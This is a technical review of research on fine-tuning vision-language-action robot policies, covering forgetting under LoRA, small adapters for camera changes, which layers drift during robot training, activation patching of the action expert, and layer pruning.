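Their remedy leaves the number of trained parameters unchanged. During fine-tuning, a second, frozen vision model called C-RADIOv3 processes the same images as the policy. An extra loss rewards the policy for keeping its activations for each image patch similar to the second model's:

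L = L_action − 0.2 × (average cosine similarity over all patches)

The two models' activations have different sizes, so a small fixed network converts one to the size of the other. When Kachaev and colleagues trained this network too, the benefit mostly disappeared. They think the network learned to reduce the extra loss by itself, so the policy's own activations no longer had to change.

They tested three policies in 13 altered versions of the simulated tasks. Averaging their results within each group gives:

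| | New objects and instructions | Changed textures and image noise | Changed positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 53% | 66% | 33% |
| LoRA with the extra loss | 61% | 72% | 39% |
| LoRA with the vision encoder frozen | 3% | 2% | 3% |

The policy with the extra loss also did better on the photographs, scoring 82.1%, above the original OpenVLA. The policies in the first two rows have the same adapters in the same places, so the number of trained parameters can't explain the difference between them. The policy in the last row had fewer trained parameters and an unchanged vision encoder, but it could hardly do anything.

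Kachaev and colleagues got the best results when they applied the extra loss at layer 16 of 32 in OpenVLA's language model. Applying it to the vision encoder's output lowered success with new objects and instructions from 61% to 55%. They conclude that most of the degradation happens in the middle and later layers, where the model combines images with language.

The gain is probably somewhat smaller than the table suggests, because Kachaev and colleagues tried many combinations of second model, layer, loss and weighting, and chose the best using the same tests that produced the main result. Several of the rejected combinations did little better than plain LoRA. The extra loss also didn't help with most of the symbols that OpenVLA had forgotten. It raised the score for colours to 82% and for shapes from 40% to 48%, but traffic signs went from 29% to 28% and weather icons from 32% to 27%. Kachaev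 and colleagues suspect that LoRA limits the recovery because it restricts how much fine-tuning can change the model.

Kachaev and colleagues' results seem to conflict with VLM2VLA's, but they trained at a learning rate of 0.0005 for 60,000 steps, while VLM2VLA was trained at one-tenth that rate for one pass through its data. In the experiments on language models, higher learning rates caused more forgetting with LoRA, so the difference in learning rate may matter more than the difference in rank (32 versus 16).

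### How 4,096 numbers can rescue a policy

A small update can also have a large effect that developers want. In *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) moved the camera in LIBERO's simulated scenes but kept the tasks the same, and π0.5 succeeded in only 48.5% of trials. They then adapted the policy with one demonstration per task, recorded from the new position.

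Their smallest adapter rescales and shifts the image tokens just before they enter the language model. If F is a token with 2,048 entries, the adapter replaces it with

F′ = (1 + γ) ⊙ F + β

where ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. γ and β each have 2,048 entries and are the same for every image, which makes 4,096 trainable numbers in a model with billions. A second method puts rank-16 LoRA adapters in the vision encoder and leaves everything else frozen.

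| What they trained | Parameters | Success from new viewpoints | Average over four kinds of visual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 48.5% | 83.6% |
| Scale and shift of the image tokens | 4,096 | 87.1% | 90.5% |
| Extra learned tokens in the prompt | 131,000 | not given | 75.1% |
| Rank-16 adapters in the vision encoder | 4.7 million | 90.8% | 94.8% |
| Standard LoRA recipe for π0.5 | 467 million | 90.3% | 94.6% |

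The last column also covers changes in lighting, background texture and image noise, which had barely affected π0.5's performance before the training. Learned prompt tokens have 32 times as many parameters as the scale and shift, but training them made the policy worse.

The position of the adapter explains how so few numbers can do so much. Every piece of visual information on its way to the language model passes through the scale and shift, so all the later layers receive different inputs even though their weights are the same. The update is not low-rank either. Suppose that a linear layer with weight matrix W produces the tokens. Multiplying its output by 1 + γ is the same as changing the weights by

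ΔW = diag(γ)W

If no entry of γ is zero, this change has the same rank as W. A rank-32 adapter on the same matrix would have many times more parameters, but its change to W could have a rank of at most 32.

The figure of 467 million is far too high for low-rank adapters alone, but it matches a recipe that also trains the whole vision encoder. The full encoder plus adapters of rank 16 in the language model and rank 32 in the action expert would total about 468 million parameters, based on the counts that Ferchau and colleagues give for π0. Li and colleagues report the same total for π0. The last two rows of the table therefore mainly compare a restricted update to the vision encoder with an unrestricted one.

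Here the restricted update did just as well, although it did much worse on Ferchau and colleagues' assembly robot. This is probably because their robot had more to learn. It had to learn new tasks with new equipment, while Li and colleagues' policy could already do the tasks and only had to compensate for a different view.

Li and colleagues conclude that the fault lies in how the policy represents space, and that its ability to plan and act is intact. Their result shows that correcting the visual input is enough, but a correction elsewhere might also work. They didn't test an equally small adapter in the language model or the action expert.

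They also offer a mathematical argument, which assumes that a change in the image tokens alters the policy's action probabilities by at most a constant L times the size of the change. Small corrections to the tokens then guarantee small errors in the actions. But their proof measures the correction by how close it brings every image's tokens to a single average token. A policy that received nearly the same tokens for every image could not distinguish one scene from another, so the theorem does not explain why the adapters work. The assumption is more useful, because its limit on the change in behaviour depends on how far the activations move and how sensitive the policy is to that movement, not on the number of trained parameters.

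On a real Franka arm, Li and colleagues adapted π0.5 to a new camera position using one demonstration and rank-32 adapters in the vision encoder. They report consistent success on five tasks, including pressing a small button, but give no success rates. They don't test visual question answering, so it is unknown whether the adaptation harmed π0.5's other abilities.

### When the count is a useful guide

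If a developer freezes the whole VLM and adds nothing to its computation, its answers to questions about images cannot change. Once the developer adds even one trainable adapter, the answers can change, and training few parameters does not guarantee that the change will be small.

When at least some parameters are trained, their number is a fair guide to how much the model forgets, provided the runs being compared share the same model, data, training targets and number of steps, and each uses a sensible learning rate. Two comparisons fit this description. The planning agent could still answer questions after LoRA but not after full fine-tuning. In the emoji task, LoRA recognized new emojis more often than full fine-tuning did from every starting model that Zhang and colleagues tried.

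Training few parameters no longer implies a small change in behavior once the training objective changes. In *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026) trained one set of LoRA adapters on a frozen OpenVLA to imitate demonstrations and another by reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries the task itself and receives a reward for progress.

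| Success rate | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 82% | 92% |
| Out-of-distribution, average | 62% | 77% |
| Changed positions and movements | 46% | 82% |
| Changed objects and instructions | 60% | 75% |
| Changed appearance | 74% | 76% |

Both policies have the same backbone and the same kind of adapter, but they behave very differently when something in the scene moves. The reward may be one cause. Another may be that the policy trained with reinforcement learning also had two million steps of its own experience, including its mistakes, to learn from.

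The length of training also matters. Poyarkov and colleagues trained an imitation policy on 2,000 demonstrations for 7,500 steps, and it reached 62% out-of-distribution success. An earlier team's policy, trained in the same set-up on 16,000 demonstrations for 60,000 steps, reached about 55%. Kachaev and colleagues also trained for 60,000 steps, so stopping sooner might have avoided some of the damage they measured.

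LoRA also offers little protection when new robot tasks replace old ones in training. *Towards Human-like Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes policies that learned ten LIBERO tasks one after another. It measures forgetting as the drop from a task's best earlier success rate to its final one. Full fine-tuning lost 76.8 percentage points on average, and a LoRA method with an added penalty for changing old outputs lost 72.6. Both averages include the tenth task, which could not be forgotten because no training followed it. Without that task, the losses are 85.3 and 80.7 points. The outcome may depend on the starting model, since *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that pretrained policies retain old tasks well.

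A developer can also change a model's behaviour after training without changing the number of trained parameters. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) aims to restore the language abilities of a finished VLA by merging its weights with those of another model, with no further training. Similarly, halving the strength of a LoRA adapter leaves the same number of weights different from the original, but by half as much.

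### A better predictor than the count

*RL's Razor* (2025) proposes measuring how far the model's outputs have moved. For a given input x, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities that the old model π₀ and the new model π give to each possible output y:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y|x) log [π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)]

This measure is zero when the two models agree completely, and it becomes very large if the new model gives almost no probability to an output that the old model rated as likely. It is calculated on inputs from the new task, so it requires no data from the old tasks. On a small image-classification problem, the same curve related this measure to forgetting, whether the model had learned from labelled examples or by reinforcement learning.

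*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship between KL divergence and forgetting. The correlation across its language models, training methods and datasets was 0.52, which would account for only about a quarter of the variation.

VLM2VLA gives another reason to doubt that divergence on robot prompts determines how much a model forgets. Training VLM2VLA-AT on rare tokens moves nearly all the probability from the ordinary digits that Gemma would have produced to ten tokens that Gemma had rated least likely. VLM2VLA-AT's divergence on these prompts must therefore be much larger than that of the version that kept the digits, yet its average VQA score was only 1.6 points lower.

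A policy with an action expert can't be compared with the original VLM on the robot task, because the original VLM gives no probabilities for continuous actions. A developer could still compare the original and fine-tuned backbones' next-word probabilities on ordinary questions about images, but would have to collect those questions, and the comparison would measure forgetting directly instead of predicting it.

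## Which layers change most when the model learns robot actions?

Which layers change most depends on the model and on what is measured. In OpenVLA's language model, robot training moved the weights most in the first layer and the last eight. In π0.5, the largest changes were in the first half. Activations can follow a different pattern from weights, because every layer inherits the changes made before it, and the clearest changes in activations so far are near the end of the language model. The number of directions a layer's update uses is also different from the size of the update. In π0, the most spread-out update was in a layer whose weights may hardly have moved.

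### Where the weights move

*Revisiting Parameter Redundancy in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two VLMs with the robot policies built from them. It measures the relative distance between the old and new weights of each attention head and each feed-forward channel (one hidden unit with its incoming and outgoing weights). The comparison covers the whole step from VLM to robot policy, whereas most others start from a model already trained on robot data.

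| Part | Prismatic to OpenVLA | PaliGemma to π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Most in layer 0 and layers 24–31; layers 1–23 fairly stable | Most in layers 1–9; slightly less in layers 10–17; least in layer 0 |
| SigLIP | Most in the deeper layers | Most in the feed-forward parts of layers 3–15 and 25–26; little in attention |
| DINOv2 | Most in the shallow layers | Not part of the model |
| Projector | Most in the later of its layers, next to the language model | Not given |

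These patterns come from colour maps, which show which layers changed more but not by how much. Zhang and colleagues think that OpenVLA's first layer adapted to the mixture of image and text tokens, and its last layers to producing actions. This explanation is reasonable, but a map of weight changes can't test it.

Part of the contrast between the two language models may come from how the gradient of the action loss reaches their layers. In OpenVLA, it reaches the early layers only through all the later ones, while in π0.5 the action expert gives it a short path to every layer. However, π0.5 was also trained on web data, which may have kept its last layers closer to their original function of predicting words. Nobody has varied one of these factors while holding the other fixed.

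Which layers change most depends on the new task as well as the architecture. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues (2026) started from five robot policies that were already trained, including π0, SmolVLA and OpenVLA-OFT. They changed one aspect of the simulated tasks at a time, collected 20 new demonstrations per task, and trained each region of the model separately with the rest frozen. The vision encoder's weights changed most when they altered the colours, contrast and noise in the images. The language model's weights changed most when they reworded the instructions, and those of the vision encoder and action head changed most when they introduced new objects.

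Within one model, the relative distances varied about tenfold between regions. In each of the 25 combinations of policy and change, the region that moved furthest on LIBERO also moved furthest on CALVIN. But Syed and colleagues acknowledge that training one region alone can force it to compensate for faults elsewhere, so the distances might be quite different if all regions trained together. Their results also come from policies that could already control a robot. They do show that two fine-tuning runs on the same policy can change different parts of it because the policy has different things to learn in each run.

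### Why activations drift more near the end

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream. If x is the input, aᵢ the contribution of attention in layer i and mᵢ that of the feed-forward part, the activation after layer ℓ is

h_ℓ = x + Σ (aᵢ + mᵢ), summed over layers 0 to ℓ

Training therefore changes the activation by

Δh_ℓ = Δx + Σ (Δaᵢ + Δmᵢ)

A change in layer 3 stays in the total at layer 30 unless something in between cancels it.

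The size of the stream matters too. *From Recovery to Drop-off* (Hackett, Denis-Remillard and Cassou, 2026) measured it in Molmo2-ER, an open VLM with 36 layers, and in MolmoAct2-LIBERO, a robot policy built from it. In both models, the stream was 100 to 1,000 times as large as any single feed-forward contribution through the first two-thirds of the layers, but just over 10 times as large in the last layers.

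Suppose training completely reverses one layer's feed-forward contribution, which is at right angles to the rest of the stream. If the stream is 100 times as large as the contribution, it changes by 2%, and the cosine similarity between the old and new activations is 0.9998. If the stream is 10 times as large, it changes by 20%, and the similarity falls to 0.98. An early layer can therefore change drastically while the similarity stays close to 1.

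### OpenVLA after a second round of training

Grant and colleagues compared OpenVLA with its fine-tuned successor, OpenVLA-OFT, which outputs continuous actions. They ran the same 50 images from each of four LIBERO suites through both models, averaged the activations at each layer, and calculated the cosine similarity between the two models' averages.

| Layer | Cosine similarity | Equivalent angle |
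|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.970–0.989 | 9–14° |
| 1–15 | above 0.999 | below 3° |
| 16–28 | falling from 0.997 to 0.980 | 4–11° |
| 31 (last) | 0.917–0.938 | 20–24° |

LIBERO-10, the suite of long tasks, gave the lowest figure, 0.917, and the other three suites gave 0.935 to 0.938. Grant and colleagues attribute the dip at layer 0 to a difference in the input embeddings. They conclude that fine-tuning reshapes the final third of the language model and leaves the early and middle layers intact.

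"Intact" is too strong a word, because averaging activations removes the differences between images. Two models could have the same average activation and still separate cups from bowls quite differently. CKA would detect such a change, but cosine similarity between averages can't. If OpenVLA's residual stream resembles Molmo's, the early layers would still show a similarity above 0.999 after one layer's contribution to the stream had changed substantially.

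Kachaev and colleagues found some evidence that the middle layers do change. In their attention maps, OpenVLA's attention to the object named in the instruction was clearest around the middle layers and became diffuse after ordinary fine-tuning. They show only example maps, but the averaged activations would miss this kind of change.

The comparison also starts from a model that was already a robot policy, and the second round of training used LoRA, so the result describes only a rank-limited update to that policy. It can't show which layers changed most when Prismatic was trained into OpenVLA, although the weight maps also point to the last layers, along with the first.

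Grant and colleagues then compared four versions of OpenVLA-OFT, each tuned on a different task suite. The similarity between these versions was 0.973 to 0.992 at layer 31 and 0.998 to 0.999 at layer 16. The versions differed much less from one another than from OpenVLA, so Grant and colleagues attribute most of the change in the late layers to the new action head rather than the choice of tasks.

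The explanation is plausible because the last layer's output used to feed a layer that picks tokens and now feeds a network that outputs numbers. But besides the type of head, the four versions also share the rest of the OFT recipe, including its removal of the one-way attention restriction. Training a version with the same recipe but discrete action tokens would isolate the head's effect.

### Depth information in a matched pair

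Hackett and colleagues avoid the late start by comparing a robot policy directly with its VLM. MolmoAct2-LIBERO has the same backbone architecture as Molmo2-ER and started from its weights. Its training had three stages:

1. The backbone learned to predict discrete action tokens from a mixture of robot and general image-text data.
2. An action expert trained on top while the backbone stayed frozen.
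3. The whole model trained on LIBERO demonstrations alone, with the expert's gradient flowing into the backbone.

Hackett and colleagues trained a new probe at every layer of both models to estimate depth from the activations at the image tokens. Depth is the distance from the camera to each point in the picture. The score is the share of pixels for which the probe's estimate was within a factor of 1.25 of the value from a separate depth-estimation model.

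| Layers | VLM | Robot policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–8 | 0.705 | 0.617 | 0.089 |
| 9–27 | 0.701 | 0.606 | 0.095 |
| 28–35 | 0.744 | 0.578 | 0.166 |
| 35 only | 0.752 | 0.506 | 0.246 |

The robot policy scored lower than the VLM at all 36 layers, and the gap widened sharply in the last layers. Between layers 28 and 35, the VLM's score rose by 0.040 while the policy's fell by 0.123. Simple rotation of the features can't explain this, because each layer of each model had its own probe.

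To find the cause, Hackett and colleagues deleted the contributions of three layers at a time and trained new probes on the final layer. Deleting the feed-forward contributions of layers 33 to 35 raised the policy's score from 0.506 to 0.584, while deleting the attention contributions of those layers raised it only to 0.537. Deleting the same feed-forward contributions in the original VLM raised its score by only 0.015. Deletion can't add depth information to the model, so some must have remained before layer 33, and the late feed-forward layers made it harder for the probes to read. They trained each probe only once, so the small differences are uncertain.

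Some of the loss arises before the late layers. The policy was already behind after layer 0, which suggests that the loss begins in the vision encoder, the connection to the language model, or layer 0 itself. When Hackett and colleagues probed only the sum of the feed-forward contributions, the two models stayed close for the first two-thirds of the layers. The early deficit therefore seems to come from the image features entering the language model, or from attention.

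Layer 35's score may not reflect a change that matters for control. The action expert never uses that layer's output, as with π0's last feed-forward layer, so depth information could disappear there without affecting the robot. This explanation does not apply to the decline that begins around layer 28, because later layers use those activations. The study covers only one pair of models and one kind of visual information, and its tests used only LIBERO scenes.

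### What the changed activations contain

Late layers can gain information about movement as well as lose information about the scene. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) proposes a method for protecting representations, but it also compares an ordinary policy, VLA-Adapter, with that policy's frozen backbone. The comparison used linear probes, fitted to the final layer just before the action tokens, to identify which of six directions the robot should move in.

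On LIBERO-Spatial, where the probes were fitted, accuracy rose from 43.8% with the frozen backbone to 86.0% after robot training. On LIBERO-Object, it was 22.8% before and 21.4% after, not far above the 17% expected from guessing among six equally common directions. Robot training made the direction much easier to read in familiar scenes but not in unfamiliar ones. The information may still exist in LIBERO-Object scenes in a form that probes fitted only on LIBERO-Spatial could not detect.

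Fine-tuning can also make a policy's activations better or worse at identifying the current point in a task. *How Much of Your VLA Is kNN* (2026) tested this by using backbone activations to look up similar moments in recorded demonstrations. Fine-tuning on LIBERO improved retrieval for five of eight policies on LIBERO and for seven of eight on the altered scenes of LIBERO-Plus. But with π0's backbone, performance on LIBERO fell from 86.9% to 17.9%. Its activations had collapsed into one cluster per task, so the nearest matches still came from the right task but were further from the right moment.

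Fine-tuning an existing policy further seems to change mainly how it chooses actions. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) compared π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs action tokens, with a copy fine-tuned on DROID. It examined which vocabulary tokens each feed-forward unit makes more likely. Almost all the largest differences were in action tokens, and the effect on ordinary words was modest. Like the OpenVLA comparison, this one is between two robot policies, and the larger damage to language may have happened earlier.

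### Text drifts in π0.5, images in OpenVLA

In *VLA-Trace*, Shi and colleagues compared three stages of π0.5 and of OpenVLA: the original VLM, the pretrained robot policy, and the policy after fine-tuning on LIBERO. They used CKA to measure the drift between stages, separately for image tokens, text tokens and the two combined.

In π0.5, the text representations changed most. In OpenVLA, they changed less than the image representations and the combined image-text representations. The CKA scores are averaged over layers, so they show which tokens' representations changed but not in which layers. Shi and colleagues also had no shuffled control to show the chance level of CKA, and they warn against reading much into its absolute values.

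The similarity between image and text representations was measured at individual layers within each model. In π0.5, it varied considerably across the middle layers and between training stages. In OpenVLA, it changed more smoothly across layers and was often weaker in the middle, with high values mostly near the first or last layers. One likely reason for the difference is that image and text tokens in π0.5 can exchange information in both directions, whereas in OpenVLA the image comes first and each token can draw only on earlier ones, so the instruction can't influence the image tokens.

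Shi and colleagues then tested which tokens the actions depend on. They blocked chosen attention links at every layer without changing the weights, and ran 200 trials per suite. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Model and blocked links | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, none | 93.5 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| π0.5, between images and text | 0.0 | 11.5 | 77.0 | 71.5 |
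| π0.5, from text to actions | 39.0 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| π0.5, both of these | 71.5 | 10.5 | 70.5 | 46.0 |
| π0.5, from images to actions | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA, none | 58.0 | 74.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
| OpenVLA, from images to text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA, from text to actions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA, from images to actions | 1.0 | 16.0 | 44.0 | 32.5 |

Results on LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one scene, show that the instruction reaches π0.5's actions mainly through image tokens that have already incorporated it. Blocking the direct link from text to actions did not reduce success, but blocking the exchange between images and text cut it to 11.5%, about what a policy would achieve by choosing one of the ten tasks at random.

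OpenVLA shows roughly the opposite pattern. Its actions failed completely without the text tokens but sometimes succeeded without direct access to the image tokens. The text tokens come after the image tokens and can absorb information from them. They also include fixed parts of the prompt as well as the instruction, so the complete failure without them doesn't prove that OpenVLA follows the instruction closely.

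In both models, the representations that drifted most were for tokens that the actions depended on less directly. With only two models, this may be a coincidence. But it means that heavy drift in π0.5's text representations is weak evidence about how the robot chooses its movements.

Blocking can make a policy fail for reasons other than missing information. On LIBERO-10, π0.5 never succeeded when Shi and colleagues blocked the exchange between images and text, but it succeeded in 71.5% of trials when they also stopped the actions from reading the text, which left the policy with even less information. Text activations that have never mixed with an image are probably so unlike anything in training that they mislead the action expert.

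Blocking links at or around one layer at a time showed how concentrated these routes are. On LIBERO-10, π0.5 had a narrow weak point where cutting access to the image reduced success to 4%. In OpenVLA, blocking the text links at several layers reduced success to zero.

### Inside the vision encoder

Robot training also changes the vision encoder, but the evidence there conflicts. In *ReVLA*, Dey, Zaech and colleagues (2024) used DINOv2's features to estimate depth before and after OpenVLA's training. The original encoder produced good depth maps. With OpenVLA's version, a simple linear probe gave maps without detail, and a more powerful network, of the kind Hackett and colleagues later used, gave the same output everywhere. Dey and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting.

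The linear probe's result is better evidence than the more powerful network's. If a linear probe can recover a blurred depth map, a more powerful network should recover at least as much, so its constant output looks like a failure of that network rather than a complete absence of depth information. If the networks were trained on features from the original DINOv2 and then reused, they could also fail just because the features had changed. The evidence is example images, without scores for individual layers.

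*VEGA* (2026) found an apparent improvement in the same encoder. It grouped image patches by feature similarity and compared the groupings from the original DINOv2, OpenVLA's version, and FiT3D, a DINOv2 further trained for spatial structure. OpenVLA's groupings agreed better with FiT3D's than with the original's. In the example images, they also looked more spatially organized.

Both findings can be true. An encoder might separate a cup from the table more cleanly while losing the fine differences in depth across the cup's surface, and picking up the cup may require only the separation. Conclusions about "the vision encoder" also cover two networks, which changed in different places according to the weight maps. SigLIP changed most in its deeper layers. DINOv2 changed most in its shallow layers, so its later layers received altered inputs even where their own weights changed little.

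### Where the update is most spread out

The most spread-out update isn't necessarily large. Ferchau and colleagues found the most spread-out update in the last feed-forward layer of π0's language model, but that layer may hardly have changed. Zhang and colleagues' map of π0.5 shows the largest weight changes in much earlier layers. The two results don't contradict each other, since the models and training runs differ, but they show why a developer shouldn't use an update's spread as a measure of its size.

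An experiment with trained policies suggests that even a single layer is too coarse a unit. *Bring Back Language to Actions* looked for parts of the weight change from PaliGemma to π0.5 that could be undone so that the model could answer questions again without losing its robot skills. One version learned a single coefficient per layer, between 0 (restore the old weights) and 1 (keep the new ones). The other split each layer's update into its singular directions and learned a coefficient for each. Both used the same training objective, which rewarded good captions and good robot actions.

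| Model | Visual question answering (VQAv2) | LIBERO-Spatial | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 8.2% | 88.0% | 90.0% | 96.0% |
| One coefficient per layer | 38.2% | 6.2% | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| One coefficient per direction | 48.7% | 89.3% | 88.1% | 93.3% |

Using one coefficient per layer restored much of the model's language ability but destroyed its robot skills, while using a separate coefficient for each direction kept both. This suggests that the changes that damaged language and the changes that hold the robot skills are in the same layers. If they were in different layers, one coefficient per layer should have been enough to separate them.

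The second version also had far more numbers to adjust, up to 2,048 for each matrix in the language model, all fitted using LIBERO scenes. Some of its robot performance may therefore come from this extra training rather than from a clean separation. But the same paper shows that the size of a weight change is a poor predictor of its effect on the robot. Shrinking the whole update of π0-FAST by 10% cut its success rates on the three suites from 70–88% to 5–17%.

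## Are the layers that change most the ones that drive the robot?

The layers that change most are often not the ones that drive the robot. In the language models of OpenVLA and π0.5, deleting the parts that robot training changed most does far less harm than deleting the parts it changed least. Policies with an action expert also seem to rely mostly on a few layers past the middle of the backbone, while the largest changes have turned up elsewhere. But some parts of the model break this pattern, and the answer also depends on the test, because a robot may fail at once when a certain layer is removed but work well without it after some retraining.

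### Deleting what changed most

Zhang and colleagues ranked the attention heads or feed-forward channels within each part of the policy by the relative change in their weights from the original VLM. They removed either the most-changed or the least-changed units and tested the policy on LIBERO-Spatial without retraining it. With nothing removed, OpenVLA succeeded in 84.7% of trials and π0.5 in 98.8%.

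| Part | Share removed | Success without the most-changed units | Success without the least-changed units |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, language model heads | 12.5% | 84.3% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, language model channels | 20% | 72.0% | 2.7% |
| OpenVLA, DINOv2 heads | 12.5% | 1.6% | 76.7% |
| OpenVLA, DINOv2 channels | 20% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, SigLIP heads | 12.5% | 83.4% | 80.7% |
| OpenVLA, projector channels | 30% | 0.0% | 54.0% |
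| π0.5, language model heads | 20% | 85.0% | 0.0% |
| π0.5, language model channels | 50% | 95.0% | 5.0% |

In the language models, the most-changed units seem to matter less than average. In a separate run on OpenVLA, the success rate was 76.3% after removing the most-changed fifth of the channels and 12.2% after removing a random fifth. DINOv2's attention heads and the projector show the opposite pattern, so the amount a unit changes doesn't reliably show how much it matters.

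Part of the result may come from ranking units by relative change. A channel of size 1 that moves by 0.1 changes by 10%, while a channel of size 10 that moves by 0.5 changes by only 5%, although it moved five times as far. The "most-changed" group may therefore contain many small units that never contributed much. Ranking units by their original size alone would test this.

Deleting a unit also removes whatever it did before robot training. To test whether the *change* in its weights matters, a researcher would have to restore the old weights instead.

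### Where the action expert reads

Activation patching tests more directly what drives a policy. A researcher runs the policy on two inputs, copies chosen activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) applies this to π0.5 and two policies with 36-layer backbones, MolmoBot and MolmoAct2. In all three, the action expert can read from every layer of the backbone. The researchers replaced the activations it reads at one layer, or at three neighbouring layers, with those from a run in which the target was somewhere else.

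They scored each patch by how far it moved the arm's planned path:

E = ⟨τ_patch − τ_old, τ_ref − τ_old⟩ / ‖τ_ref − τ_old‖²

Here τ_old is the path without the patch, τ_patch the path with it, and τ_ref the path the policy plans when told to fetch the other object in the scene. E is 0 if the patch has no effect in that direction and 1 if it redirects the arm completely.

A few layers account for most of the effect. In MolmoBot, patching layer 24 alone gave an E above 0.5, and patching three layers around it gave almost 0.7. The best three-layer patch gave an E above 0.7 in π0.5 and above 0.4 in MolmoAct2.

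The researchers then built versions of MolmoBot whose expert reads only a few layers, and ran each one on the same 3,000 simulated episodes:

| Layers the expert reads | How they made the policy | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| All 36 | Released version | 46.9% |
| 23–25 | Trained this way from the start | 46.7% |
| 24 | Trained this way from the start | 45.6% |
| 23–25 | Adapted from the released version | 45.1% |
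| 24 | Adapted from the released version | 44.5% |
| 12 | Adapted from the released version | 17.8% |

The policy that reads three layers needs a third less computation, partly because the backbone can stop after layer 25. The first 23 layers are still needed because they compute what the expert reads later. The saving also doesn't show that the released policy ignores its other 33 connections, since the path still moved appreciably when the researchers patched every connection except the strongest ones. Retraining probably lets the expert get the same information from fewer layers.

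With π0.5 on a real robot, an expert limited to layers 14–16 succeeded in 67 of 100 trials, compared with 64 for the original. With so few trials, the limited version's true success rate could be anywhere from about 10 percentage points lower to 16 points higher.

### What the expert receives

The patches also suggest that the information passed to the expert is mainly the target's location. Suppose an apple is on the left, a banana is on the right, and the instruction is to pick up the apple. In a second run, the objects have swapped places and the instruction asks for the banana, so the target is on the left again. Copying the expert's input from the second run into the first hardly changed the arm's path (|E| ≤ 0.022 at every layer). If that input had carried the object's name, the arm should have turned right towards the banana. Copying from runs with the target on the other side did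 redirect the arm.

Earlier layers hold information about where the objects are and which one the instruction names. Patching the image tokens there changes where the policy locates the objects, and patching the noun in the instruction changes which object it selects.

Grant and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by recording activations in one task and injecting them throughout another. When they injected activations into two late layers of π0.5's action expert, the model followed the recorded task's path in 99.6% of episodes, regardless of the scene. In 50 trials on a real UR10e arm, they moved the object 10–15 cm from its position during recording, and the arm still went to the old position every time.

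In π0.5, the weights changed most in layers 1–9, well before the layers that the expert mainly reads. The two findings are compatible because the early layers prepare the target's location. MolmoAct2's LIBERO version lost the most depth information in layers 28–35, but patching the backbone's activations anywhere from layer 27 onwards moved the path by less than 0.1% of the full distance. The largest known loss in that model is therefore in layers that hardly affect where the arm goes, unless the extra LIBERO training changed which layers the expert mainly reads.

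This reassurance does not apply to OpenVLA, which has no action expert. All the information that determines its actions passes through the last layer, where its activations also drifted most in the second round of training.

The patching experiments cover only the first moment of an episode, with 13 pairs of objects in two positions. A later stage, such as closing the gripper, might depend on other layers, although the limited policies completed whole tasks.

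### Pruning layers before fine-tuning

Nobody has to know what a layer does to find out whether a robot needs it. Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Finetuning Vision-Language-Action Models Requires Fewer Layers Than You Think*, removed layers from finished policies before fine-tuning them. They chose the layers as follows:

1. Run the policy once on a small sample of robot data and save the activations after each layer.
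2. Calculate the CKA between each layer and the one before it.
3. Group neighbouring layers into a block wherever the score is above a threshold.
4. Keep the first layer of each block, and remove the most redundant of the others until the model reaches the chosen size.

Success stayed roughly level until they had removed about half the layers. In their main comparison they were more cautious with π0, removing six of its 18 layers from both the VLM and the action expert, which shortened training by 28%. Average success on LIBERO was almost unchanged:

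| Policy | Full depth | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.6% | 93.9% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.9% | 93.0% |
| SmolVLA | 77.2% | 76.8% |

With a tenth of the LIBERO data, the pruned π0 did better than the full model (84.6% against 77.7%). Nguyen and colleagues think a smaller model is less prone to overfitting. Across ten tasks on real robots, GR00T N1.5 averaged 73.5% before pruning and 75.4% after, but the change on individual tasks ranged from 15 points worse to 20 points better.

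### Similar neighbours can still have drifted

Nguyen and colleagues use the same formula as studies of drift, but they compare different things:

similarity of neighbours = CKA(layer ℓ − 1, layer ℓ), within one model

similarity across training = CKA(layer ℓ before, layer ℓ after), between two checkpoints

Suppose robot training changes only layer 3, and layer 8 adds little to the residual stream. Layer 8's activations then closely resemble layer 7's, so its first score is near 1. Its second score may still be low, because the change in layer 3 affects the activations of both layers. A layer that transforms its input heavily, but in exactly the same way before and after training, has a low first score and can have a second score of 1.

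π0 may be a real example. The six layers that Nguyen and colleagues removed were 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9. All of them fall within the range where π0.5, which has the same backbone, showed its largest weight changes. If π0 changed in the same places, robot training altered these layers substantially and yet the policy could do without them after fine-tuning.

### Needed now, or needed after retraining?

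Zhang and colleagues object to judging redundancy after retraining. Removing the least-changed fifth of OpenVLA's language channels cut the success rate to 1.5%, but LoRA fine-tuning raised it to 86.5%, slightly above the intact policy's rate. They argue that retraining repairs the damage, so such a recovery doesn't show that the channels were redundant.

*Drop-Then-Recovery* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes importance, which is the immediate damage, from recoverability, which is the performance after fine-tuning. Recoverability is more useful to a developer who is going to fine-tune anyway, while importance is more informative about how the current policy works.

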